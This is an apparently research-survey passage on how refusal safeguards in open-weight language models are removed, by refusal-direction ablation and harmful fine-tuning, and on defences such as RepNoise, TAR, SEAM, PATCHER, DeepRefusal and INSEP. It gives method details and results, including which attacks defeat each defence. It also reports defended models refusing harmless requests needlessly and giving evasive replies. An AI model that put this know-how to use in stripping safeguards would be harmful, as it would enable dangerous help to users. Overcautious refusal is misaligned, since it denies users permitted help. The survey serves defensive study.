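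The result on optimism is the most secure because Fafuła registered the prediction before collecting the data. Two other registered predictions were less well tested. One concerned low-confidence decisions, but the threshold was so low that almost no decisions fell below it. The other was that the edited models would use fewer words expressing doubt. They did, but Fafuła chose the list of words only after collecting the data.

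The cause of the shift is less clear. The same third party produced both abliterated models and has not fully published its procedure. Fafuła also didn't compare them with models given an unrelated edit of similar size. The experiment therefore shows that these two models make different decisions from their originals, but not that the refusal direction itself affects optimism. It also covers only one role and one task, in Polish.

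Modified models can also differ from their originals in ways unrelated to refusal. The abliterated Gemma came with an outdated file for formatting prompts, which garbled its instructions in the first run. Fafuła discarded that run and repeated it with the correct file. An earlier pilot, in which different software had compressed the original and modified models, had suggested that abliteration removes low-confidence answers. In the clean comparison, the abliterated Gemma gave more of these answers than the original.

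### Willingness and competence

A model that no longer refuses may still be unable to do what the user asks. In the larger pairs that Young tested, a second automatic judge classified only 75.1% of the edited models' non-refusals as harmful. Young also cites an experiment by David and Gervais in which removing a direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50.

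In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) separated the two by testing programming models of three sizes from the same family. They asked each model to introduce a common security flaw into safe code. The resulting code could be used to train software that detects such flaws. The ranges below cover 70 samples from two collections of code.

| Model size | Refused before removal | Refused after removal | Succeeded before removal | Succeeded after removal |
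|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 0–7% | 0–2% | 32–50% | 25–48% |
| 7 billion parameters | 5–73% | 0% | 22–94% | 89–90% |
| 14 billion parameters | 100% | 0% | 0% | 88–97% |

Removing refusals made the most difference to the largest model, which had refused every request but could do the task once it stopped refusing. It made no difference to the smallest, which had rarely refused and often failed, sometimes by copying the safe code and only adding a comment, or by changing the wrong part. If this pattern holds more widely, removing refusals adds more risk as models become more capable, because a more capable model can do more of what it had been refusing to do.

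The experiment is weaker evidence that removal leaves ability intact, because the models in the table had already been screened for damage. Carleo and colleagues checked each edited model before the main test, and their procedure was to redo any edit that left too many refusals or damaged the model's output. The study also covers only one kind of flaw and one family of models.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal*, examined defensive work instead, using original and abliterated versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6. They asked the models to find, classify and repair security flaws, and defined usefulness as

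usefulness = share of usable answers × quality of those answers.

A single success rate doesn't show whether a model lacks skill or lacks the willingness or reliability to give usable answers. If one model gives usable answers to half its tasks and gets 40% of those right, it solves 20% of the tasks. A less skilled model that always gives a usable answer but is right only 20% of the time has the same success rate.

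On most of the simpler tasks, both versions nearly always gave usable answers. The original Gemma was slightly better than the abliterated one at detecting flaws across all wordings of the request (58.4% against 57.2%), while the abliterated Qwen was slightly better than its original. Both abliterated models were better than their originals at pointing to the faulty line of code, though all four versions were usually wrong. The abliterated Gemma's first guess was right 10.1% of the time, against 9.0% for the original, and the abliterated Qwen's was right 7.0% of the time, against 4.1%. This advantage can't come mainly from answering more often.

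The largest gap appeared when Gemma had to repair flaws in Java programs. Li and colleagues presented each of 59 flaws in three ways: as an ordinary code review, as an authorised security review, and in technical security language. The abliterated version gave a usable answer in 120 of the 177 attempts, and the original in 53. The gap depended heavily on wording. The original model gave 32 usable answers with the ordinary wording, 13 when the request mentioned authorisation, and 8 with the technical language. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) likewise found that telling a model that the work is authorised does not reliably reduce refusals and may increase them.

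Only six of the abliterated model's repairs passed every test, compared with two of the original's. These were 5% and about 4% of each model's usable answers, so the abliterated model's lead came mostly from giving more usable answers. With so few successes, the test could easily miss a modest difference in skill.

The abliterated model's lead disappeared when requests used ordinary wording. Li and colleagues repeated the repair task on Python, C and C++ programs using only that wording. Across these programs and the ordinary Java requests, the original model repaired 15 of 195 flaws and the abliterated model repaired 10. The benchmarks define success differently and the counts are low, so these results are not good evidence that abliteration made the model worse at repairs, but they give no sign that it made the model better.

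## Developers' tests of defences against retraining

A fine-tuning attack removes a released model's safeguards by training it further, usually on harmful questions with full answers. This is slower than deleting a refusal direction, which requires no training. Even so, Qi, Panda and colleagues needed only six training steps to make Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had no defence against retraining, comply with most harmful requests. Since 2022, several groups have tried to alter models before release so that such training fails or becomes impractical. Other researchers have since defeated some of these defences, but the developers' tests show how each one is supposed to work and which weaknesses its developers already knew about.

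### What a defence has to achieve

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, defined the goal as a model so hard to adapt to a harmful task that an attacker would rather start from scratch, while other people can still use and adapt it as usual. The defence can increase how much data the attacker needs, how much computing, or both.

The researchers tried the idea on a small BERT-style model, which classifies text instead of writing it. Their method used meta-learning, which means training a model with a view to how it will behave after further training. It largely prevented the model from learning to identify gender and did not harm its ability to classify professions. Simply training the model to do badly at the blocked task did not make retraining much harder.

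Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, restate four conditions from their earlier work that a language model must meet to count as immunised:

- **Resistance.** The smallest number of training steps that pushes the model's harm score above a chosen threshold should be as large as possible.
- **Stability.** The defended model should do ordinary tasks about as well as the original.
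- **Generalisation.** The defence should hold when the attacker trains on examples that the defender never saw.
- **Trainability.** Harmless fine-tuning should work about as well, and take about as long, as on the original.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and the best attack produces harm scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 after 100, 200 and 300 steps. The model's resistance is then between 200 and 300 steps, and whether that is enough depends on the attacker's budget. Resistance is defined by the fastest successful attack, so a test that tries only a few attacks can overestimate it but can't underestimate it.

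### Representation noising

Ordinary refusal training mostly changes whether a model uses its harmful knowledge. Representation noising, or RepNoise, tries to remove the knowledge from the model's activations. Rosati and colleagues trained on pairs of replies to the same harmful question, one harmful and one safe, and minimised

L_safe + α × L_noise − β × L_harmful.

L_safe is the model's prediction error on the safe replies, and minimising it preserves the model's acceptable behaviour. L_noise measures how far the activations on harmful replies are from random numbers at every layer. L_harmful is the prediction error on the harmful replies, and the minus sign means that training increases it. α and β set the balance between the terms. The method skips words that the two replies share, because the model must still be able to process the question.

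Noise should leave retraining little to recover. If two harmful texts produce activations of (3, 1) and (1, 4), later layers can still distinguish the texts, so an attacker only has to reconnect each pattern to the right continuation. If both texts instead produce random draws from the same distribution, the activations no longer indicate which text the model was reading, and the attacker has to rebuild the distinction in the earlier layers. Increasing L_harmful alone can leave the original activations intact and change only how the last layers use them.

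In one test, Rosati and colleagues held some layers fixed while they applied the defence. Fixing most of the later layers made little difference, but the defence failed completely when they fixed the earliest layers.

In the main test, the team retrained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions and answers at three learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each step. They used batches of eight, so 10,000 examples amount to 1,250 steps. A classifier then scored the model's replies to new harmful questions, giving higher scores to more harmful replies.

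| Defence | Before attack | Lowest rate, 1,000 examples | Lowest rate, 10,000 examples | Highest rate, 1,000 examples | Highest rate, 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| More refusal training | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| RepNoise without the noise term | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

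Additional refusal training gave no protection. Without the noise term, the defence helped mainly against the weakest attack, as the example suggests.

On most measures, the defence did little harm to ordinary use. Scores on seven standard tests changed by no more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the defended model learned five harmless writing tasks as well as the original did. But it was more cautious with harmless questions that sound dangerous. It complied fully with 71% of them, compared with 88% for the original, mostly because it more often mixed an answer with a refusal.

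The test in the table was the best case for the defender, as Rosati and colleagues acknowledge, because they had trained the defence on the same examples that the attacker used. In a harder test, they withheld whole categories of harm, such as violent crime, from the defence's training and then attacked with those. Harm scores stayed at or below 0.14. But the withheld examples came from the same public collection as the training examples and had the same style of question and answer.

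RepNoise failed when the attacker's questions came from a different collection than the defender's. After retraining on 100 harmful questions and answers from that collection, the defended model scored 0.74, about as high as an attacked model with no defence. When the team added 230 other questions from the same collection to the defence, the score fell to 0.01. RepNoise therefore seems to block only retraining on text that resembles what the defender used, which is a serious limit when the attacker chooses the data.

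It also failed at higher learning rates and, at the highest rate in the table, after a second pass through the 10,000 examples. The result also depended on the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. At that rate, the defence survived three passes with one seed but failed within one pass with another. The team reported results for a single seed in the main test because of this sensitivity.

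The evidence that RepNoise works by removing information is mixed. Rosati and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether a text was harmful. The classifiers were less accurate on a model defended with a large β, but the main results come from a version with a much smaller β. In that version, accuracy fell by only 0.003 on average, which could be chance. The classifiers only distinguish harmful from harmless text, so they may have missed a loss of finer details. Still, the version that resisted attacks best was not the one that lost the most of the information they measured.

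### Simulating the attack during training

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) takes Henderson and colleagues' approach of simulating the attack and applies it to chat models. Its method, TAR, starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. TAR copies the weights, runs a 64-step fine-tuning attack on the copy, and measures how harmful the copy has become. It then works out which change to the weights would reduce that harm, applies the change to the original weights, and discards the copy. The cycle repeats 100 times for refusal safeguards and 750 times for safeguards against dangerous knowledge.

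If θ stands for the model's weights, TAR looks for the θ that minimises

λ₁ × average of H(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × R(θ).

Here attack(θ) is the model's weights after a simulated attack, and the average covers several kinds of attack. H is low when the attacked model is still safe. R is the prediction error on ordinary text plus a penalty for moving the activations on that text away from their original values. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each goal counts.

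The difficult part is working out how a change to the original weights affects harm after the attack. An exact calculation requires tracking how every attacked weight depends on every original weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, a full table of those dependencies would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. TAR avoids this by treating the attacked weights as θ + d, where θ is the original weights and d is the total change caused by the attack, which is held fixed. If d doesn't depend on θ, any change to the original weights changes the attacked weights by the same amount. The gradient calculated at the attacked weights can then be used to update the original weights directly.

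A model with one weight shows when this approximation is reasonable. Suppose each step of the attack closes a tenth of the gap between the weight and 4. A weight that starts at 1 moves to 1.3 after one step, and a weight that starts at 2 moves to 2.2. Raising the starting point by 1 therefore raises the end point by 0.9, which is close to the 1 that the approximation assumes. After 64 steps, it would raise the end point by only 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.001. If each step closed only a thousandth of the gap, the figure after 64 steps would be 0.999⁶⁴, or about 0.94. The approximation therefore suits short, gentle attacks and gets worse as attacks become longer or more forceful.

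Reusing each simulated attack also saves computation. The weights partway through a 64-step run are the result of a shorter attack, so one run supplies attacks of many lengths.

The choice of H was crucial. To prevent the recovery of dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to make the attacker's prediction error as large as possible. The model learned to make the error rise sharply in the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered quickly. They then rewarded the attacked model for spreading its predictions evenly over its roughly 128,000 tokens, which kept the error high throughout the simulated attack. To preserve refusals, they used a measure that falls as the attacked model comes to prefer refusals to harmful answers.

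The developers tested the knowledge version on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, which varied the training data, learning rate and training algorithm. Each attack ran for 500 steps, about eight times as long as the simulated ones. They measured danger with a multiple-choice exam on expert knowledge related to weapons, where guessing gives 25%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

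| Subject | No defence | TAR before attack | TAR after attacks (average) | Best other defence after attacks | Other subjects, no defence | Other subjects, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 61.3 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 44.3 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 41.3 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

After most of the attacks, the TAR models did little better than guessing. But TAR also lowered their scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 points. A smaller λ₁ reduced this drop in the biosecurity model from 12.6 points to 4.8, but raised the average score after attacks from 35.2% to 39.9%.

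The refusal version did much less well. After five fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. (The paper's text gives 61.7%, but both of its tables give 63.9%.) Before any tampering, the TAR model was easier to jailbreak than the ordinary one (31.4% against 14.7%), and its score on a conversation test had fallen from 8.1 to 6.3. Tamirisa and colleagues treat the jailbreak rate before tampering as a lower priority and suggest combining TAR with a stronger ordinary safeguard.

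TAR also depends on developers anticipating the attack. After a two-stage attack, an early version of the biosecurity model answered 58.7% of the hazardous questions correctly. Adding a short simulation of that attack to the training reduced this to 29.7%, but developers can make such a repair only before they release the model. The final models were still less resistant to some attacks, including some that used unfamiliar learning rates and some that trained only a small set of added weights.

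After the paper's first release, the team corrected two mistakes. The ordinary training text had contained hazardous material, which left the model open to certain prompts. A software fault had also made the test attacks present data in orders already used to train the defence. After the fixes, the results at 500 steps held up across different data orders, but those at 1,000 steps varied from run to run.

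Harmless fine-tuning still worked on the biosecurity model. Training it on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% and its hazardous-knowledge score by only 2 points. Attacks that failed to recover the dangerous knowledge also left the model with poor general ability. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this a problem for the attacker, but they note that honest users could ruin a model by accident if their data contained some of the forbidden material.

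### Making harmful training destructive

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) aimed for this kind of damage in *Self-Destructive Language Models*. Their method, SEAM, is meant to make a model worse at everything else whenever training makes it more harmful. An attacker would then have to choose between a model that refuses harmful requests and one that no longer works.

SEAM trains the model so that two gradients point in opposite directions. One gradient is how the prediction error on harmful answers changes with each weight, and the other is the same for ordinary answers. SEAM measures their agreement by the cosine, which runs from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions.

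Suppose a model with two weights has a harmful gradient of (2, 1) and an ordinary gradient of (1, 2). The cosine between them is (2 × 1 + 1 × 2) / 5 = 0.8. An attacker who steps against the harmful gradient with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the weights by (−0.2, −0.1). To first order, this changes the error on ordinary answers by 1 × (−0.2) + 2 × (−0.1) = −0.4, so the harmful training also makes the model slightly better at ordinary tasks.

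Now suppose SEAM turns the ordinary gradient to (−1, −2), which makes the cosine −0.8. The attacker's step is the same, but it now raises the ordinary error by (−1) × (−0.2) + (−2) × (−0.1) = 0.4. The coupling works in both directions, so a training step on ordinary data, (0.1, 0.2), also raises the harmful error by 0.4.

SEAM makes the attacker's most obvious direction destructive, but it removes every useful direction only if the two gradients are exactly opposite. At a cosine of −0.8, a move along (−1, 1) still lowers both errors, each at a rate of 1. This calculation describes only the first step from the released weights, because both gradients change as the weights move.

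Two more terms in SEAM's training objective support the trap. One raises the error on harmful answers, so that an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model. The other trains the model to refuse harmful requests, using refusals written by GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues found that this second term preserved ordinary abilities better than training on ordinary answers did. SEAM estimates how the cosine depends on the weights by changing them very slightly and recalculating the gradients. Like TAR, it therefore doesn't need to compute an enormous table.

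Wang and colleagues applied SEAM to five Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 training steps, and compared it with five other defences, including RepNoise and TAR. They report that models defended with SEAM kept their ordinary abilities and could still learn harmless tasks. These models stayed the least harmful of those compared under light attacks, and became unusable under attacks with higher learning rates or more data.

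The attacks and the defence drew their harmful examples from the same public collection, though no example was used in both. RepNoise also did well under this condition, but attacks using examples from another collection then defeated it. Collapse also protects a model only if a little more training can't undo it.

### Longer simulated attacks

TAR simulates 64 steps of an attacker's training, but a real attacker can train for thousands. Tamirisa and colleagues had already found that longer simulations made models more resistant, but each update to the defended model needs a new simulation. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which needs less computation because it reuses each simulated attack many times.

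PATCHER runs a simulated attack for 300 steps and records only the total change in the weights, the attack vector. If an attack moves a model with two weights from (1, 1) to (1.4, 0.7), the attack vector is (0.4, −0.3). Suppose the defender then adjusts the original weights to (1.1, 1.2). PATCHER doesn't run the attack again. It adds the old vector and takes (1.5, 0.9) as the place where an attack would now end. With δ for the attack vector, the defender minimises

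α × L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L(θ),

where L is the prediction error on safe replies to harmful requests, and α was 0.5 in the main tests. The model thus learns to refuse both before the attack and after it.

In the main experiment, PATCHER went through 15 rounds. Each round simulated a 300-step attack and used the resulting attack vector for 1,000 updates, for a total of 4,500 attack steps. Simulating a new attack for each of the 15,000 updates would have taken 4.5 million steps. Training took 2.25 times as long as ordinary refusal training, or 1.55 times as long when attack and defence ran in parallel.

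The main test of PATCHER used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model than those in the TAR and RepNoise tests. The attack trained all of the model's weights for 2,000 steps on a mixture of harmful answers and school mathematics. On three sets of harmful requests, the attack's success rates were 18.2%, 18.1% and 26.5% with PATCHER, compared with 56.0%, 38.8% and 58.6% for a model that had received only ordinary refusal training. The two models had similar mathematics scores after the attack. On Llama-3-8B, PATCHER reduced the success rate on the first set from 90.7% to 56.4%.

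Unfamiliar attack data weakened PATCHER but did not always defeat it. After retraining on harmful answers from a second collection, the attack success rate on the first set of requests was 37.1% with PATCHER and 70.4% with ordinary refusal training. With a third collection, the rates were 71.4% and 76.1%.

The size of the benefit depends heavily on the judge. The figures above use Qwen3-Max as the judge and count only replies with the highest harm score. The same paper gives results from four other judges. The table shows the average success rate over the three sets of requests.

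| Judge | Ordinary refusal training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6% | 16.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 21.4% | 15.7% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 13.5% | 10.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.5% | 11.5% |

PATCHER does best with every judge, but its lead shrinks from 30 points to between 3 and 6. A student labelled 650 replies by hand and found 137 harmful, close to the 139 that Qwen3-Max flagged, which is some reason to trust that judge. But the student and Qwen3-Max agreed on only 108 of the harmful replies, and the totals can't show whether the judge treats replies from different defences equally.

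PATCHER's developers also looked for attacks that would work against it. When they changed only the training algorithm, the average success rate ranged from 4.0% to 44.9%. A moderately higher learning rate weakened the defence, and training a small set of added weights at that rate raised the success rate above 60%. A training objective that the simulated attacks had not included raised it above 40%. Defended models also learned mathematics less well when users trained only a small set of added weights, scoring 16.6% to 20.0%, compared with 29.6% after full training. Many ordinary users rely on that kind of fine-tuning, so the defence partly fails to keep models trainable.

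The defence was weak when the simulated attack ran for 50 steps. It improved quickly up to 300 steps, but further steps added little. The developers suggest this is because the simulated and real attacks use different data, so their paths diverge as they get longer. If so, more computing alone won't make the method much stronger.

### What the theory proves

RepNoise, SEAM and PATCHER each come with mathematical proofs, while the evidence for TAR is experimental. None of the proofs guarantees that a defended model will withstand any particular number of training steps.

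Rosati and colleagues come closest to a theorem about resistance to retraining. They borrow a model of training that estimates the probability that the released weights will change into harmful ones. By their theorem, this probability is lowest when the activations carry as little information as possible about the harmful input, which the noise term is meant to achieve. To derive this result, they leave out the randomness of training and set to zero a term for how gradients spread out or converge, which they admit might matter a great deal.

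The argument itself also has problems, so the theorem is better understood as a motivation for the method than as a guarantee. The formula includes the factor e^(L_start − L_target), where L_start and L_target are the prediction errors on harmful text at the released weights and at the attacker's goal. The proof requires this factor to fall as the starting error rises, but as written it grows. With a target error of 1, raising the starting error from 2 to 4 increases the factor from about 2.7 to about 20. The proof also relies on an upper limit, since the information that reaches the output can't exceed the information in the activations. But lowering that limit doesn't necessarily reduce what reaches the output. If 2 units reach it, lowering the limit from 10 units to 6 has no effect. The limit guarantees success only at zero, and the classifier results suggest that the real models were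 far from that.

SEAM's theorem is sound but narrower. It bounds the error in the method's shortcut for calculating how the cosine between the two gradients changes, and the bound shrinks as the method moves the weights by smaller amounts. This supports the claim that training pushes the gradients apart as intended, but the theorem does not cover what happens once an attacker starts changing the weights.

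PATCHER's developers prove a limit on how far the defender's update can stray from the ideal one. If the real attack lasts T steps and the simulated one S steps, the relative error is at most about

η × [A × T + B × (T − S)],

where η is the learning rate, and A and B depend on how quickly the gradients change and how large they are. The proof assumes that the attacker uses the same data and learning rate as the simulation, follows the plain gradient, and stays in a region where the gradients change smoothly.

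The theoretical case for longer simulations is that they shrink the second part of the formula. But the first part remains even when S equals T. It comes from treating the attack's total change as fixed, the same approximation that failed in the one-weight example after many large steps. The formula also doesn't explain the size of the measured improvement. Against a 2,000-step attack, going from 50 to 300 simulated steps reduces T − S from 1,950 to 1,700, so the limit on the error falls by at most 13%. The real error may have fallen faster, but the proof doesn't show this.

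Casper and colleagues think a defence can make safeguards harder to remove, but not impossible. An argument for this view is that the undefended model is one possible setting of the weights, so some change to the weights would always restore it.

Standard results about gradient descent show how a defender might slow retraining, and why learning rates appear so often among the defences' failures. If a defence makes the error on harmful data fall 100 times more slowly at each step, an attacker can take steps 100 times as large, unless training becomes unstable. A defender might therefore limit the step size by making the slope change much faster along one weight than another. Suppose it changes by 100 per unit along the first weight and by 0.01 along the second. Training is stable only if the learning rate is below 2/100 = 0.02. At that limit, each step closes at most 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 of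 the remaining distance to the minimum along the second weight, so halving the distance takes about 3,500 steps. Training algorithms that adjust the step size separately for each weight can remove much of this delay.

The cost of training a comparable model from scratch limits what any of these defences can achieve. An attacker who can afford that doesn't need to break a defended model, so Tamirisa and colleagues exclude such attackers from their analysis.

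## Developers' tests of defences against direction removal

Developers have tried to block direction removal in two ways. Some train the model to keep refusing after the direction is removed, and others make the direction hard to estimate.

### Training refusal to survive removal

In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) used ReFAT, which removes the refusal direction while a model trains. They fine-tuned three chat models to refuse harmful requests, removing the direction from the models' activations about half the time, so the models had to learn to recognise harmful requests by other signs. They also trained the models on harmless conversations with nothing removed. Because training changes the activations, they recalculated the direction every few steps.

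Yu and colleagues expected this defence to protect against jailbreak prompts as well as edited weights, because jailbreaks also suppress the refusal direction. When they reset the direction to its usual value on harmful requests, four kinds of jailbreak mostly stopped working.

ReFAT reduced the success rate of direction removal from 53.3% to 10.4% on Llama-3-8B, from 85.6% to 21.1% on Mistral-7B, and from 92.8% to 18.8% on Gemma-7B. Ordinary refusal training on the same data left Llama's rate at 50.8%. General-knowledge scores changed by less than one point.

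DeepRefusal, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, calculates the direction before training and keeps it fixed. During training, it deletes the direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens. It also starts some replies with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer and trains the model to refuse from there. The success rate of removal fell from 92.5% to 0.2% on Llama-3-8B and from 78.9% to 0% on Gemma-7B, but only from 90.4% to 36.9% on Llama-2-7B. The Llama 3 version also resisted removal of directions estimated in other ways, including sets of perpendicular directions like those Wollschläger and colleagues found.

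The result depends on how often training deletes the direction. DeepRefusal selects each layer with probability p, and each token within a selected layer with the same probability, so it alters a share p² of the activations. At p = 0.3, it alters 9% of them, and removal still succeeded 73.5% of the time. At p = 0.5, it alters 25%, and the success rate fell to 3.3% (the main test, with the same p, gave 0.2%). Raising p to 1 increased refusals of harmless requests from 28.5% to 49.5%. Xie and colleagues don't report this rate for the original model, so it is unclear how much DeepRefusal raises it overall.

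Abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) simulates an edit to the weights. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) calculate a direction at every layer and delete the most damaging one from a copy of the model. They then calculate a weight change that would make harmful answers less likely in the edited copy, and apply that change to the original weights. TAR uses the same shortcut when it simulates retraining.

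ART reduced the success rate of removal from 93% to 49% on a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, and from 99% to 65% on Llama-3.1-8B. The test was harsher than the one on which DeepRefusal got much better results, because Kuo and colleagues tried dozens of edits and counted a request as unlocked if any of them produced a harmful answer. ART also raised needless refusals on the Gemma model from 0% to 11%. Used alone, ART gave no protection against retraining.

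### Longer refusals and false signals

Ordinary refusals depend heavily on their first few words. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, therefore fine-tuned models on extended refusals, which explain at length why a request is unacceptable. This is meant to spread the refusal signal over many tokens, so that deleting one direction removes less of it. They tested the defence on Llama-2-7B-Chat and two small Qwen2.5 models. Removal lowered the defended models' refusal rates by at most 10%, compared with 70–80% for ordinary models. The evidence is narrow. According to a survey by Brugere and colleagues of how developers tested these defences, this one was tested against only one removal method and was not compared with rival defences.

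*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) describes a method that hides the refusal signal instead of strengthening it, without fine-tuning. The method edits the parts of the network that write the refusal signal so that they write a faint random pattern, the alias, in its place. It then edits the parts that read the residual stream so that they respond as if the original signal were still there.

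For example, suppose a harmful request used to add (4, 0) to the residual stream, and the alias for (1, 0) is (0.03, −0.04). The request now adds (0.12, −0.16), with length 0.2 instead of 4. The attacker's difference in means should then mostly reflect other differences between the two sets of requests, such as topic. But the alias is the same for every request, so an attacker who isolated it could delete it like any other direction.

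Truong measured refusal on a scale where higher scores mean stronger refusal.

| Model | Undefended, before removal | Undefended, after removal | With aliases, before removal | With aliases, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.0 | 5.7 | 10.2 | 7.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.1 | −16.0 | 7.2 | −1.3 |

The scores don't measure how many harmful requests each model answered. On Gemma, where the improvement was larger, the defence also cut the model's score in school mathematics from 56.2% to 33.6%. Truong adds that aliases are useless if the original weights are already public, since an attacker can edit those instead. The same is true of every defence in this section.

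*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) also edits a finished model, but it adds a strong false signal for the attacker to find. Suppose the real refusal signal is (4, 0), and a decoy adds (0, 20) where the attacker measures activations. The measured difference is (4, 20), which points almost entirely along the decoy. Deleting that direction from the real signal wherever the decoy is absent leaves about (3.8, −0.8), so the first number keeps 96% of its value. According to Young, decoys reduced the success rate of an automated removal tool on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 88.7% to 18%.

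### Making harmful and harmless requests overlap

ReFAT, DeepRefusal and ART don't try to bring harmful and harmless activations closer together, so an attacker can still measure a direction between them. INSEP, which Brugere and colleagues introduced in November 2026, trains the model to make the two groups overlap along that direction.

To measure the overlap, INSEP first calculates how far each request lies along the difference in means. It then computes a separability ratio:

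d = (harmful average − harmless average)² / (harmful variance + harmless variance).

A group's variance is the average squared distance of its members from the group's average. Suppose two harmful requests lie at 5 and 7 along the direction and two harmless ones at 1 and 3. The averages are 6 and 2, and each variance is 1, so d = 4² / (1 + 1) = 8. If training moves the harmful requests to 2 and 6 and the harmless ones to 1 and 5, the averages become 4 and 3 and each variance becomes 4, so d falls to 1² / (4 + 4) = 0.125. The groups now overlap because their averages are closer and each group is more spread out.

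Shrinking all the activations by the same factor would not lower the ratio. Halving all the numbers in the first example halves the gap to 2 and reduces each variance to 0.25, so d is still 2² / 0.5 = 8.

A model that treated every request alike would have a ratio of zero, but it would be useless. INSEP therefore minimises a sum of four terms:

λ_d × d/d₀ + λ_r × R + λ_c × C + λ_p × P,

where d₀ is the ratio before training and the λs set the weight of each term. R is the prediction error on the original model's own refusals of harmful requests. C is the error on its own helpful answers to harmless requests. Brugere and colleagues leave out cases where the original model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one, so that INSEP doesn't reinforce those mistakes. P is the error on refusals that have to follow an agreeable opening, such as "Sure, here is".

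At each training step, INSEP draws 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and lowers the ratio for the 64 from each group that are easiest to tell apart. It changes only a small set of added weights. In Llama-3.2-1B, training reduced the average gap between the groups from 2.13 to 0.09 and raised the standard deviation within the groups from 0.39 to 1.33.

The defended model could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Brugere and colleagues measured how often a random harmful request lies further along a direction than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. The defence lowered this from 0.997 to 0.488 for the attacker's direction, but left it at 0.999 for another direction, calculated to account for the spread of the activations. Deleting this second direction gave the defended model an average harm score of 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.395 for the undefended model.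 The second direction probably reflects what the requests are about, since it already separated the two groups in the first layer of the original model.

### A comparison of seven defences

Brugere and colleagues tested INSEP and six other defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The six were ReFAT; ART; refusal aliases; circuit breakers, which disrupt the activations that lead to harmful replies; latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains a model against harmful changes to its activations; and Booster, a defence against retraining. They did not test DeepRefusal, extended refusal or decoys.

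Four of the five attacks edited the weights: plain direction removal, the corrected version by Marshall and colleagues, removal of several directions at once, and an automated search over different edits. The fifth began the model's reply with an agreeable opening and let the model continue. For most attacks, the team trained each defence three times and ran the attack on each version with three samples of requests.

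They combined the results into one score:

composite = (1 − harm) × lowest behaviour score × share of exam accuracy kept.

The behaviour scores are the shares of replies that are coherent, address the question, and don't needlessly refuse. Only the lowest of these counts towards the composite, so a low refusal rate can't offset incoherent replies. With LAT, for example, Llama-3.2-1B had a harm score of 0.003, but it refused about 87% of the harmless test requests and kept 66% of its exam accuracy. Its composite was therefore (1 − 0.003) × 0.132 × 0.66, or about 0.09.

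The table gives averages over the models. The last column counts the models on which a defence's composite, averaged over the five attacks, was lower than with no defence.

| Defence | Composite, average of five attacks | Composite, most harmful attack | Average harm | Worse than no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.799 | 0.741 | 0.083 | 0 of 8 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.563 | 0.323 | 0.308 | 3 of 8 |
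| ART | 0.556 | 0.403 | 0.352 | 2 of 8 |
| LAT | 0.517 | 0.215 | 0.225 | 2 of 8 |
| Booster | 0.474 | 0.225 | 0.377 | 3 of 8 |
| None | 0.469 | 0.170 | 0.499 | – |
| ReFAT | 0.391 | 0.230 | 0.586 | 5 of 8 |
| Refusal aliases | 0.378 | 0.326 | 0.162 | 4 of 7 |

INSEP had the highest average composite score on every model, but only narrowly beat ART on Mistral-7B (0.629 against 0.614). Every other defence did worse than no defence on at least one model, though for circuit breakers the difference was never more than 0.013.

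Some of the lowest harm scores came from models that often failed to give relevant or coherent replies. Refusal aliases gave Gemma-2-2B a harm score of 0.007, but only 17% of its replies addressed the question. With circuit breakers, Mistral-7B scored 0.011, but 38% of its replies were incoherent. With ART, Llama-3.2-1B had a milder form of the problem. It gave evasive replies, such as claiming not to understand the question, to about a third of 500 sampled harmful requests, but it never gave a harmful answer when the team pressed it further.

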